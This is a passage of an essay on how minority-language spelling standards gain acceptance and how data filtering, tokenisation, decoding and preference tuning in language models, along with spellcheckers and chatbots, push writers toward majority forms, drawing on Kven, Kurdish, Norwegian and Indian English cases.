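This tolerance was a model for Kven, a much smaller language in the far north of the country. Kven is related to Finnish, and many people used to call it "dirty Finnish" or a dialect. Norway recognised it as a language in 2005. Two years later a council of five linguists began to plan a written standard, which a separate board representing teachers, the media and religious organisations had to approve. Pia Lane, who grew up in a Kven-speaking village and sat on the council, describes the process in the volume she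 edited with Costa and colleagues.

The council's main dilemma was how much variation to allow. Speakers were more likely to recognise themselves in a standard with many optional forms, but learners might find one with fewer options easier. The board chose a compromise between the eastern and western dialects that allowed some local differences.

### Frozen actions

The most useful part of Lane's account for anyone thinking about software is her description of a grammar or a dictionary as a "frozen" action, the material result of things that people did earlier. Linguists recorded speakers, a council argued about endings, a board voted, and an author wrote the book. A reader of the finished book doesn't see the arguments. People then use the book for new actions, such as teaching a class or writing another textbook, and the old choices make some of these easier and others harder.

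Some Kven speakers in the western village of Pyssyjoki still pronounce a sound like the *th* in "this", and writers from the village spell it *đ*. Speakers in the east lost the sound long ago. Because there was little research on Kven grammar, the first grammar, published in 2014, relied heavily on existing texts, most of them from Pyssyjoki. The grammar and the dictionary now use *đ* throughout, though nobody had set out to put the west above the east. Lane says that such choices build a particular user into the standard, whether or not its makers intend it.

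In an older example, from German, the publishers of the Duden dictionary merged a rulebook for printers into their edition for the general public in 1915. According to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, this brought in rules on punctuation and other matters that reformers had been unable to get through the 1901 conference. In 1955 the education ministers made the Duden binding in schools in cases of doubt. Rules from a printers' handbook thus became part of what teachers marked children on, without anyone having to win the original argument over them.

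Freezing can also help a standard gain acceptance. In 2014 Lane's assistant filmed 35 people reading Kven texts, including a children's story. One of them, Henry, from Lane's own village in the east, said beforehand that people were trying "to construct a language" and that Kven seemed foreign to him. After reading the story, he said it was easier than Finnish and that he knew the words. Another sceptic, Anna, said she would like to learn to read her "own language".

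This is encouraging, but the comparison was with Finnish, which both had found difficult, and reading a children's story is very different from writing a letter in the same spelling. Still, it suggests that people may object to the idea of a standard and then like the text written in it. A survey about the idea alone could miss this.

### A standard that sounds like nobody

Many speakers of minority languages, by contrast, like the idea of a standard until somebody uses it to correct them. Bernadette O'Rourke, another contributor to Costa and colleagues, overheard Diego and Anxo arguing in a bar in Galicia, in north-western Spain. Diego had learned Galician at home in the countryside. Anxo had grown up in a city speaking mostly Spanish, learned Galician at school and gone on to teach it. When Anxo corrected Diego's Spanish-sounding words, Diego replied that he had learned to speak this way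 from his mother and grandparents.

The linguists Susan Gal and Kathryn Woolard have called a standard language a "voice from nowhere" because it is supposed to belong to no particular village or class, so that anyone can use it. This works fairly well for French or German, which have state backing. But people often value a minority language because it is tied to a particular place. A standard that doesn't sound like the speech of any place loses that appeal without gaining the power of a national language. Gal also describes a "double stigma", in which speakers whose language already had less prestige than the national one are now judged to speak the minority language badly too.

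Soviet planners created a written standard in the 1930s for Evenki, a language of reindeer herders and hunters scattered across Siberia. Lenore Grenoble and Nadezhda Bulatova, writing in the same volume, call the standards of that period a spectacular failure and blame policies that ignored what users needed and thought. That must be a large part of the explanation, but even a well-liked standard would have struggled, because the state also required schools to teach Russian and later made teaching in indigenous languages optional.

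The practical case for having a standard is also strong. Before Kven had one, speakers who wanted to write took courses in Finnish, where teachers told them to write as they spoke. They did, and got their work back covered in corrections. Most of the "mistakes" were ordinary features of Kven. With a Kven standard, these writers have something to cite when a teacher calls their language wrong, and schools have a set form to teach. Many Kven activists also felt that a "proper" language needed a standard.

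Even people who can't use a standard may be glad that it exists. Haley De Korne found this among speakers of Isthmus Zapotec in southern Mexico, where many people who had never mastered the written language were proud of its alphabet and literature. But teachers worried that a proposed norm, which marked tone as well as consonants and vowels, was too much for their pupils to learn. The linguists and teachers working on it later suggested marking tone only where a word would otherwise be ambiguous. This seems better than requiring every mark or giving up on a standard.

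### Thirty million speakers and no single spelling

Manding, a group of closely related West African varieties, has at least 30 million speakers, so its lack of a single written standard has little to do with size. Speakers from Guinea, Mali and Burkina Faso can talk to one another freely, but each country has its own official spelling in Latin letters, as *The Social Life of Orthography Development* (Donaldson, 2015) explains. Mali changed its system in 1982, and people there may still use the old letters, the new ones or French spelling conventions.

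One obstacle to a shared standard is the belief that a good spelling should match pronunciation exactly. Pronunciation varies from place to place, so the closer a spelling comes to one variety, the worse it fits the others. Donaldson thinks this belief helps explain why African governments after independence tended to spell words as they were pronounced locally instead of agreeing on spellings that worked across borders.

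Many Manding speakers write short notes in Arabic script, which they learned in Quranic schools. Usually no official body has set rules for this, but writers broadly follow the same habits. Donaldson argues that every act of writing slightly reinforces one way of spelling or another. If enough people depart from the official rules, the authorities often change them to match what people write.

The strongest competitor to the official spellings is N'ko, an alphabet invented in 1949 by Sulemaana Kantè, a Guinean with no formal training in linguistics. Kantè then wrote more than a hundred books in it, on subjects from medicine to history, and translated the Quran. His followers teach the alphabet and still sell the books. In 2013 Donaldson saw someone use N'ko to write Manding on a government form, although the official script is Latin.

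The official Latin spellings offered people much less. Civil service jobs and secondary education require French (or, in some countries, English or Portuguese), so learning to write Manding in the official spelling does little for a career. N'ko doesn't lead to a government job either, but it gives learners a body of books to read and a movement to join.

### Conditions for acceptance

Linguistic quality is a poor predictor of which standards people accept. *Bot* is more regular than *Boot*, but Germans rejected it. Consultation is also a surprisingly poor predictor. The Cornish negotiators heard from every camp and produced a spelling that none of them loved, while people adopted ZH, which came out of a meeting under military occupation, and N'ko, which one man created. Consultation may well make a standard fairer, but it doesn't ensure that people will use it.

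The cases better support five conditions for acceptance. These are rules of thumb because there are so few cases, and a standard can probably survive without meeting one or two of them. They apply to anyone who sets a language form for others, whether a ministry or a software company.

1. The form is close to what people already write. Where few people write the language yet, it is close to how they speak. The German reforms that succeeded changed little, and Henry came round to written Kven when he recognised the words.

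2. People meet the form in things they use anyway, such as schoolbooks, exams and newspapers. This can work even against their wishes, as the voters of Schleswig-Holstein found, so widespread use doesn't prove that people agreed to it.

3. Writing the form gets people something they want, such as a qualification, a job or good books to read. The official Manding spellings mostly failed here, as did the Jalonke primer.

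4. Where groups differ, each can find its own form in the finished product. An option that exists only in the rules, like *pedn* in the Cornish textbooks, doesn't count for much. A spelling that everyone can read in their own way, like the Breton *zh*, may do the same job without any options.

5. People know where the form is compulsory and can use another elsewhere without a penalty. The German court drew this line clearly, and the Cornish compromise covered only public bodies and education. The evidence for this condition is the thinnest, because in both cases it may have calmed opponents without persuading any of them to switch.

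## How does a language model come to favour one written form?

A language model looks certain to meet the first of these conditions, because it learns to write from text people have written. Suppose a word has two accepted spellings, A and B, and web pages use A 70 percent of the time. We might expect a model trained on those pages to write A about 70 percent of the time too.

The finished model may well write A every time, even if nobody planned it. Which spelling reaches the user depends on people who have mostly never heard of one another, from those who maintain a list of language codes to the raters who compare chatbot answers. Any of them can shift the balance between A and B, and a few can remove B completely.

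### Sorting the web by language

Governments and writers are the first to influence which form a model favours, because a model can learn only from text that exists. Turkey banned the public use of Kurdish from 1923 to 1991, and the web has less Kurdish as a result. Developers also need access to the text. In South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province of Italy, about 300,000 people use a local dialect every day and often write it on WhatsApp. They do most of their formal writing in Standard German, so a program that collects public web pages will presumably find much more Standard German than dialect, along with some output from earlier models.

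Developers then sort the pages by language, usually with the help of ISO 639-3, an international list of three-letter language codes. SIL, a Christian organisation with roots in missionary Bible translation, maintains the list, so it has some say in which languages are recognised. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) calls these codes a gatekeeper, because the big catalogues of language data can't track a variety without one. The title is South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?", and several chatbots said yes when Platzgummer asked them. It is hard to check how well they understand South Tyrolean, because it has no code of its own. The catalogues file it under Bavarian, which has some 15 million speakers.

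A language code doesn't guarantee much text either. Upper Saxon has a code and about two million speakers, but Platzgummer and colleagues found no Upper Saxon in OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts. The largest Bavarian text there had about 156,000 words, roughly the length of one long novel.

The main Kurdish varieties all have language codes, but their resources are very unequal. Platzgummer and colleagues count about 200 hours of transcribed speech each for Central and Northern Kurdish, 20 for Hawrami, 10 for Southern Kurdish and 2 each for Zazaki and Laki. Google and Microsoft translate only Central and Northern Kurdish. Sometimes a company has to pick among varieties that share a name, as Google did when it added Romani to its translation app.

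### Pages that fail the quality test

Most of the web is advertising, menus and junk, so developers filter it. Some filters are simple rules. One popular rule for English keeps a page only if it has at least two occurrences of common words such as *the* and *with*. Others are small programs that developers train to tell text they consider good from ordinary web pages. These programs score every page, and developers discard those below a cut-off.

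*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that one standard set of English filters kept only 2.1 percent of the text in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Which text a filter keeps depends on what the developers consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) concluded that one widely used filter favours writing from "a narrow, powerful sector of society". In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and on pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL pages. AAL made up 0.18 percent of the documents in a lightly filtered collection and 0.0009 percent in one restricted to educational pages, a two-hundredfold difference.

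Those percentages are rough, because Deas and colleagues relied on a program to identify AAL. Native speakers checked a sample of the texts it picked from one collection and found recognisable AAL features in fewer than half. Some of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The texts that did have AAL features were often imitations, such as advertisements from company accounts. So the text that survives filtering can give a model a sample of a variety that is distorted as well as small.

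A filter can also change the mix of forms within a variety. One of the collections exists in two versions, with and without pages that contain banned words. The banned words have nothing to do with grammar, but sentences that leave out *is*, such as "he running", were the most common AAL feature in the unfiltered version and much less prominent in the filtered one.

The same thing could happen to two spellings, A and B. If a filter keeps half of the pages that use A and a quarter of those that use B, perhaps because B is more common in chat forums, the 70/30 split becomes about 82/18. This can happen without anyone looking at the spelling. The rates here are invented, and filters for a small language may behave differently from filters for English.

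Developers may not need such strict filters forever. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on filtered and unfiltered text. The smallest did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) eventually did better without any. The larger models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. But this took a lot of computing, and the tests were all in English.

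Teams working on small languages usually have little text and little money. The more relevant study for them may be *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which found that German models learned more from repeated passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. According to the paper, nothing in principle prevents applying this approach to other languages. But German has so much text that plenty remains after strict filtering, which is hardly true of Hawrami.

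### Rewriting before training

Filtering makes B rarer, while normalisation can eliminate it. Mohammadamini and colleagues standardised the spelling of loanwords such as "culture" and "hydrogen" in their collection of TED subtitles, choosing either the form the Kurdish Academy of Language recommends or the most frequent form in the subtitles. Under the frequency rule, a 70/30 split becomes 100/0. A model trained only on the result would have no examples of B, and no later setting could restore it.

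The team could also have stopped after the first, less drastic step, which repaired character codes, made punctuation and numbers uniform, and separated punctuation marks from words. Few writers would object to any of these changes, and they accounted for three quarters of the reduction in the number of distinct words. The other quarter came from the two tables of spelling corrections, which include the contested forms.

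### Cutting words into pieces

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, the pieces that the model will read and write. The usual method starts with single characters, or with the bytes that computers use to store them. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the list of units reaches a size the developers have set. As a result, rare words are split into more tokens than common words, which take only one or two.

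Platzgummer and colleagues describe an older model that splits the English word *tokenization* sensibly into *token* and *ization*. It splits the Irish word, *ionchomharthú*, into *ion*, *cho*, *m*, *hart* and *hú*, which breaks up the letter pairs *mh* and *th*. Companies often charge by the token, so people pay more to say the same thing in a language whose words are split into more tokens. The paper cites a 2023 comparison in which most languages cost two to three times as much as English, and Odia, a language of eastern India, cost more than fifteen times as much.

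Script matters too. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, that a plain English letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter takes two. Kurdish in Arabic script therefore has a disadvantage that Kurdish in Latin script mostly avoids.

Of two rival spellings, A will probably become a single token while B stays in, say, three pieces. The model can still write B, but only by predicting all three pieces correctly. If it starts B 30 percent of the time and gets each of the other two pieces right 90 percent of the time, it completes B only 24 percent of the time. In about 6 percent of cases, it starts B but ends up with something neither camp would accept. Shani and colleagues find that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers correct for tokenisation and the amount of text, so better design could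 remove part of the problem. Their review compares whole languages and doesn't measure how far a model shifts between two spellings of one word.

### From 70 percent to 100

Suppose these steps leave the shares of A and B unchanged. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities roughly match the text, so it gives A a probability of about 0.7 and B about 0.3. The form the user sees then depends on how the program uses those probabilities to choose between them, a step engineers call decoding.

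The main setting is the temperature, T. The company that runs the model usually sets it, though programmers who build on the model can often change it. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The chance of getting A is then

p_A^(1/T) / (p_A^(1/T) + p_B^(1/T))

where p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities for the two spellings. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and A appears 70 percent of the time. At 0.5 the program squares both numbers, and A's chance becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the likelier spelling, so A appears every time.

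Lowering the temperature makes a model less likely to pick odd or wrong words, which is useful in translation. It also makes the model less likely to pick a minority spelling, because the formula takes into account only how probable a form is, not whether it is a mistake.

When a word has more than two spellings, lowering the temperature reduces the rarest spelling's share by the largest proportion. The Kurdish verb "to use" has at least four forms. If their shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 would change them to about 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent.

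Chatbots also go through preference tuning before release. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. This reward model gives each answer a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned in earlier training. The strength of the penalty is usually written β (beta).

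In the standard version of this method, the optimal chatbot multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. For two answers that differ only in spelling, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. If the gap equals β, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.72. They rise from 7:3, or 2.33, to about 6.34, which increases A's share from 70 percent to about 86 percent.

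| Setting | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, or temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest form | 100% | 0% |
| After tuning with a gap of one β in favour of A, temperature 1 | 86% | 14% |
| After the same tuning, temperature 0.5 | 98% | 2% |

Tuning can also make B the more likely spelling, if the raters prefer it by more than about 0.85 β. A program that always picks the most likely form will then never write A. A fairly small group of raters could thus lead the program to write B even though most writers use A.

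This can happen even if raters have no opinion about spelling, because they may find an unfamiliar form a little careless. Some developers also use language models as raters, and those seem to react similarly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people and models rated how careful and formal utterances were, some of them in unconventional spelling. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated. A contested spelling isn't always unconventional, so the effect on A and B could be smaller.

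For simplicity, the calculation treats each spelling as a single choice, although temperature applies to every token. It also assumes that the model has learned the shares exactly, that tuning reaches its theoretical best, and that the reward gap comes from spelling alone.

The least realistic assumption is that nothing in the context favours either spelling. A user who writes B in a question makes B more likely in the answer, and may be able to get another script by asking for it. A model that has used A in its first paragraph will probably keep using A, so at a temperature of 1, seven out of ten documents might use A throughout, instead of every document mixing the two. The figures apply to someone who gives the model no hint, such as a learner who doesn't yet know there is a choice.

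The formula does not itself favour the official spelling. If most people online ignore an academy's ruling, the model will tend to reproduce their spelling. Platzgummer and colleagues note that more people accept standard languages as "best" than use them, and that language models could therefore end up reinforcing other forms.

### Scores that depend on spelling

Developers use test scores to decide whether to keep any of these choices, so the people who write the tests have a lot of influence. The usual translation tests penalise spellings that differ from the reference translation, as the makers of the Kurdish subtitle collection pointed out. BLEU, the measure they used, scores a translation from 0 to 100 according to how many of its words and short phrases match the reference.

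Mohammadamini and colleagues trained a translation model on their subtitles three times. It scored 11.34 with only the technical cleaning, 13.51 with the general table of spelling corrections added, and 15.18 with their own table added as well. They conclude that inconsistent spelling is part of the reason for weak Kurdish scores.

That is surely right, but the numbers don't measure how much better the translations became. The team also scored the original model, which had never seen the subtitles, and its score rose from 4.71 to 5.47 over the same three steps. That model had not changed, so the rise must come from changes to the text used in scoring. Some of the trained model's much larger gain may also come from matching the reference spelling more often. A Kurdish reader might not notice that part of the improvement, or might dislike it.

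Many varieties have no test. Platzgummer and colleagues checked five well-known multilingual test sets and found Central Kurdish in four, Northern Kurdish in three, and Southern Kurdish, Hawrami, Zazaki and Laki in none. A company could make its output worse in any of those last four varieties without lowering its scores on these tests.

Better tests are possible but expensive. In *Language and Speech Technology for Central Kurdish Varieties*, Ahmadi, Jaff and colleagues (2024) tested translation, speech recognition and language identification on subdialects of Central Kurdish and published their data. Other researchers have proposed a score to distinguish text in a dialect from standard language with a few dialect words added. Platzgummer and colleagues put the cost of one test set covering 29 languages at close to $80,000, even though its makers started from existing English questions.

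### One narrator's Kurdish

The fullest account of such choices accumulating in one system concerns speech. In *Central Kurdish Text-to-Speech and Its Application in Speech-to-Text Translation*, Mohammadamini, Shamsi and Tahon (2026) present three computer voices that read Central Kurdish aloud. In September 2026 Asadpour published a review comparing their paper with the files they had released. The system isn't a language model, but Kurdish text goes through many of the same stages before entering it.

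The team started from F5-TTS, a speech program trained on Chinese and English. It works with a fixed list of 2,545 symbols, which includes Greek and Korean letters but lacks many Kurdish ones. The team therefore used a converter to turn Kurdish spelling into symbols for sounds, most of which were on the list. Asadpour points out that, in principle, the team could instead have added Kurdish characters to the program and trained it further.

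The converter has to resolve ambiguities in Kurdish spelling. The letter و can stand for *w* or *u*, the letter ی for *y* or a long *i*, and the Arabic-based script doesn't write the short *i* at all. AsoSoft's *Kurdish Grapheme-to-Phoneme Convertor* describes how the program generates every possible pronunciation of a word, then uses a ranked list of rules about Kurdish sounds to choose one. Its makers report 100 percent accuracy on the two letters and about 95 percent precision on the short vowel. They take these results as evidence for one side of the spelling debate, that Central Kurdish doesn't need any new letters.

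Accuracy here means agreement with the pronunciations in the makers' test data, but Asadpour's complaint is about words with more than one accepted pronunciation. The converter can list several candidate pronunciations, but the team's setting keeps only the first. The team trained the voices without the others, so a user can't get them by rewording a request. The text cleaning also turned every plain *r* at the start of a word into the marked one. This changes a word's spelling in a translation system but its pronunciation here, with no exception for loanwords or for speakers who say the word differently.

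The scoring was unlikely to reveal any of this. To measure how intelligible the voices were, the team had a speech recogniser transcribe them and counted the errors. The same recogniser had produced the first draft of the training transcripts, which people then corrected. If a voice always pronounced an ambiguous vowel the way the recogniser predicted, that pronunciation would not add to the error count.

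The three computer voices in aranemini's release, *F5-TTS Central Kurdish*, each imitate one person. Two are audiobook narrators, a woman and a man, and the third is a man recorded in a studio. In a listening test with 88 people, the woman's computer voice scored 4.08 out of 5, the studio voice 4.06 and the other man's 4.01. Asadpour notes that a lead of 0.02 is tiny compared with the margins of error, and that the three voices rank in the same order as the human recordings behind them. Even so, the release describes the woman's voice as "suitable for general-purpose applications". A developer in a hurry will probably choose it, and her way of reading a book aloud then becomes the standard for computer Kurdish in that developer's app. The release doesn't record which part of the Kurdish-speaking area she or the listeners come from.

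The team had sensible reasons for nearly all of this. Starting from an existing program let them build a good voice from eleven hours of audiobooks, in two days on a single graphics processor. No variety of Kurdish has enough recordings to train a system of that quality from scratch. They thought the converter was precise enough because they regard Central Kurdish as "almost a phonemic language", meaning its spelling nearly always shows its sounds. They also wrote that three speakers were too few for a system that could speak in many voices. They have not ignored other varieties, since Mohammadamini and Tahon (2026) released speech recognition resources for Southern Kurdish the same year.

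They didn't really choose the licence either. It forbids anyone to distribute modified versions because the audiobooks' writers and narrators gave permission on that condition. Asadpour argues that this restriction could make the converter's decisions very hard to undo, since a developer from a region where people pronounce a vowel differently can correct the voice for their own use but can't publish the result. The law is unsettled on whether such a licence covers a trained model at all, but few volunteers will want to test the question in court.

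### Parallel standards

Asadpour's objection to settling contested spellings by rule rests on a broader argument that written Kurdish has parallel standards, which different communities maintain under different states, rather than one standard with departures from it. Kurds write Sorani in Arabic script and Kurmanji in Latin letters, but Kurds in Iraq also write Kurmanji in Arabic script, and Kurds in the former Soviet republics have written in Cyrillic. On this view, the converter favours one community's standard through a setting that the paper never mentions.

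The argument is strongest where one community's tools handle another's language. Asadpour expects researchers to reuse the Kurdish recipe for Badini, a Northern Kurdish variety, or for Hawrami. They would inherit a converter built for Central Kurdish, probably without realising how many decisions are built into it. The argument is weaker for the short *i* within Central Kurdish, where the people who disagree share a script and have an academy that at least issues recommendations. A default there still favours somebody, but it doesn't impose one community's standard on another.

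Communities also borrow standards without help from software. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *Hawrami Kurdish TTS dataset 1.0*, Hawrami writers used to follow Persian conventions but have largely adopted the Central Kurdish alphabet since it was standardised. A developer who uses that alphabet for Hawrami is following a choice many writers have already made.

Southern Kurdish writers may not get to choose in the same way. Platzgummer and colleagues worry that developers will take the shortcut of giving them slightly adapted Central Kurdish tools. They predict that some speakers would shift towards Central Kurdish online, while others would abandon Kurdish there for Persian or Arabic, which most speakers under 50 already know well. The paper has no data on how Southern Kurdish speakers respond to such tools.

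The same paper expresses much less concern about South Tyrol, where nearly everyone is comfortable in Standard German and will probably use it with a chatbot. It cites a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who were more interested in technology that understands dialect than in technology that produces it. The survey didn't analyse South Tyroleans separately, and nobody seems to have asked them specifically. If they share this preference, a model that understands *Versteasch du mi?* and answers in Standard German may be close to what they want.

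## What do spellcheckers, writing assistants and chatbots do to written usage?

A model's preference for one spelling matters only if it affects what people write. The best official evidence comes from Norway, where dictionaries list every permitted form of a word. A tester can therefore identify errors without favoring one permitted form over another.

The sentence *Mange blautdyr gjømmer seg nede på botnen* ("Many molluscs hide down on the bottom") is correct Bokmål, Norway's majority standard. Most people would write *bløtdyr*, *gjemmer* and *bunnen* instead, but the official spelling allows both sets of words. A spellchecker that underlines *botnen* is marking as an error a form that the norm body chose to allow.

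### Red lines under correct words

Språkrådet (2025), the Language Council of Norway, tested the spelling and grammar checkers in Microsoft Word, Apple Pages and Google Docs, which nine in ten Norwegian pupils use. It tested them around the start of 2025 and again, with new texts, that June. For each standard, the council wrote one short text full of mistakes and another with none. The error-free text included between 22 and 28 "traps", the council's term for permitted forms that are less common than their alternatives.

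In June the programs found only 30 to 60 percent of the real mistakes in Bokmål and 40 percent of those in Nynorsk, the minority standard. Missing a mistake is a fault in the software, but it doesn't settle a dispute over usage. The traps show whether a program overrules a choice that the writer is entitled to make. In the error-free Nynorsk text, the three programs marked 19 words as wrong, and for 13 of them they suggested a Bokmål word or a more conventional form. Judging by its score, Docs made 12 of the 19 markings.

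The programs also marked 19 words in the error-free Bokmål text, but the pattern was weaker there. Pages made 11 of those markings, and the council often couldn't tell what had triggered them. Word and Docs made the other eight, and in six of these cases they suggested a more conventional form. So some false alarms seem to be random, while others push writers towards the majority form. The numbers are so small that different test words could have changed the proportions.

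Språkrådet's *Test av skriveprogrammer på norsk* (2026) describes a third round of testing, from February and March 2026, with seven programs and 30 traps in each standard. On average, the programs marked 10 percent of the traps in Bokmål and 6 percent in Nynorsk. Docs marked about 30 percent in both, and the council said it seemed to steer writers most. Word marked none of the Nynorsk traps, down from about a quarter in June 2025.

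Docs still got the best total score of the three big programs. The council's formula gives 60 percent of the weight to finding mistakes, 25 percent to suggesting a correct alternative and 15 percent to leaving permitted forms alone. The last measure has a low weight partly because some programs also marked words that the council hadn't meant as traps, which makes the figure less certain. But a school that chose among the three by total score would get Docs, which rejects correct Norwegian words most often.

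Some users think the programs mark unusual but correct forms more often than they did a few years ago. The council says this could be a sign that the programs use machine learning and go by how often a form occurs in their data. Its own figures don't show a steady increase. Docs marked about 69 percent of the Nynorsk traps in the first round, 55 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third, although the words were different each time.

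Older spellcheckers also made strange errors. Riksmålsforbundet, an association that promotes a traditional form of Bokmål, recounts an earlier complaint from the council to Microsoft that the company's checker rejected *jerv*, the ordinary word for a wolverine, but accepted the Danish word *mod* and a few words that don't exist in any language. The Nynorsk version also lacked the spelling changes that Norway had made in 2012. It could therefore mark correct new spellings as errors, with no AI involved, only an outdated word list.

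The council is strict about this because of how pupils treat the programs. It wrote in 2025 that writing software was well on its way to replacing dictionaries as pupils' answer key, and should therefore be as reliable as a school dictionary. This is plausible, but the council tested only the programs, so we don't know how many children who type *botnen* and see a red line change the word.

Norway is also a favourable case, because its law requires schools to use software that follows the official spelling, and the council met separately with Microsoft, Apple and Google to go through their results. Even so, the council found little improvement. A committee for Kven or Cornish would presumably find it harder to arrange such meetings.

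### Chatbots that mix permitted forms

In October 2024 the council also tested ChatGPT's writing in both standards and counted 2 to 3 errors per 320-word page in Bokmål and about 8 in Nynorsk.

Språkrådet's *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025) describes a larger test that the council ran in April and May 2025. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the French chatbot Le Chat each wrote ten factual texts and ten short stories in each standard. NorMistral, a model from the University of Oslo, wrote somewhat fewer. The instructions asked for "correct Bokmål" or "correct Nynorsk" and gave no other guidance on language. Six experienced editors on the council's staff marked the errors, and two of them then went through every text again.

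| Errors per 100 words | Bokmål, all errors | Nynorsk, all errors | Bokmål, grammar only | Nynorsk, grammar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 1.48 | 2.61 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Copilot | 1.28 | 2.35 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Le Chat | 2.23 | 3.36 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| NorMistral | 1.35 | 2.27 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Every chatbot tested did worse in Nynorsk than in Bokmål, and the gap was widest in grammar, which here includes spelling and inflection. Copilot made 15 times as many grammatical errors in Nynorsk as in Bokmål. That ratio is so high mainly because its Bokmål was nearly error-free, and its Nynorsk was about as good as ChatGPT's.

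The totals for 2025 look worse than those for 2024 partly because the editors now also counted faulty logic and phrases that no Norwegian would use. Excluding these, ChatGPT made about 3 errors per 320 words in Bokmål, about the same as in 2024, and between 5 and 6 in Nynorsk, down from 8. Companies have since released much stronger models, so today's rates are probably lower.

Most of these were errors by anyone's standard, such as a Bokmål word for "the dolls" in a Nynorsk story. But the grammar category also includes many cases in which a chatbot switched between permitted forms. Norwegian writers may choose a form but are expected to keep to it, so the editors counted switching as an error. The council notes that this may inflate the Nynorsk figures, because Nynorsk permits so many alternative forms.

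A chatbot that standardised Nynorsk by always writing the most common form would never make the mistake of switching between forms. Some of the variety in written Nynorsk was therefore still reaching the output in 2025, although the forms were mixed inconsistently. The council didn't count which permitted forms the chatbots used most, so a chatbot could avoid rare forms altogether and still do well on this test if it was consistent.

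The editors also found 40 English borrowings, less than one per page, most of them phrases translated word for word. ChatGPT, for example, had a cup of coffee "offer" a woman a new start. The council seems more worried about the chatbots' habit of ending factual texts with a vague summary. It warns that this style could spread into official Norwegian, a prediction the test could not check.

### More Nynorsk, by machine

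Translation software has made it much cheaper to publish in Nynorsk. The news agency NPK uses it to turn reports written in Bokmål into Nynorsk, and Riksmålsforbundet estimates the error rate at about 1 percent. Public bodies have started using a similar program, Nyno. The law requires at least a quarter of the state's documents to be in each standard, and many agencies have long struggled to produce enough Nynorsk.

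An error rate of 1 percent is well below the chatbots' rates in 2025, though the two counts probably don't cover the same things. Translating from Bokmål is also easier than writing from scratch, because the two standards are so similar that a program can often keep the sentence structure and change the words.

This benefits a minority standard. People read Nynorsk in news and official letters that many of them would otherwise have read in Bokmål, and other standards were helped to gain acceptance by appearing in things people already read. A small agency could hardly translate that much news by hand.

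But an error rate doesn't measure which optional forms the program picks, because all of them are correct. If it always writes *vi* for "we" and never *me*, every newspaper that prints its translations unchanged will do the same. Nynorsk could then become more visible but less varied. Many supporters of Nynorsk might accept that trade-off, but they should be aware of it.

### "Kindly do the needful"

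Most experiments on writing assistants concern English, so they can only suggest what to look for in a small language. Models are trained on far more Indian English than Kurdish, and Indian English has its own newspapers and publishers to sustain it. The same tool might do more harm to a small language, or it might work so badly that nobody uses it.

"Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" is an ordinary line in an Indian office email. A model asked to improve it may produce "Please complete the task & respond promptly". *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives this example. The researchers gave five small open models 1,490 emails, news articles and social media posts, mostly in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian or American English, and asked each model to make each text more professional and grammatically correct. They then checked which words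 and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English were left, using a list of 108 such markers. They also tried two milder instructions.

Under the first instruction, the models removed 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers, or 53 percent. They removed expressions of politeness and respect, such as *kindly* and *respected sir*, 71.5 percent of the time, but distinctive vocabulary, such as *prepone* (to move something to an earlier time), only 37.1 percent of the time. This would make sense if the models were preserving the meaning of the text, because *kindly* adds little to the request. But the word also shows how the sender regards the recipient, which can matter just as much in an office.

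The paper's headline figure is much lower, an average loss of 10.26 percent per text across all three instructions. The milder instructions can't explain the difference, because the average under the first one alone was 11.56 percent. The difference would make sense if most texts had no markers and were counted as zero, but the paper says it left such texts out. The 53 percent is easier to interpret because it comes from a simple count of markers.

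Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29 percent. In one model, this instruction also led to more cases where words like *kindly* stayed in the text but lost their original tone. Qwen3-8B kept the most regional expressions but strayed furthest from the meaning of the original texts, so it may just have been a worse editor. Forcing the program to copy the marked phrases cut losses by 47 percent in a trial on 200 texts. No speakers of these varieties judged the results.

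A user who asks a model to make an email sound more professional may be glad to lose "do the needful", particularly if the email is going to London. But the request leaves open whose idea of professional English to use, and the models mostly used one from outside India.

Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* found the same tendency in GPT-4. The model replaced Nigerian features in news copy and rated Nigerian versions of a text as less professional than standard English ones, citing "informalities" or "errors". The study used only four pairs of texts, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is only an illustration. Still, the usage of educated Nigerian newsreaders helps define the local standard, and much of what GPT-4 corrected was already right by that standard.

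### When autocomplete writes half the essay

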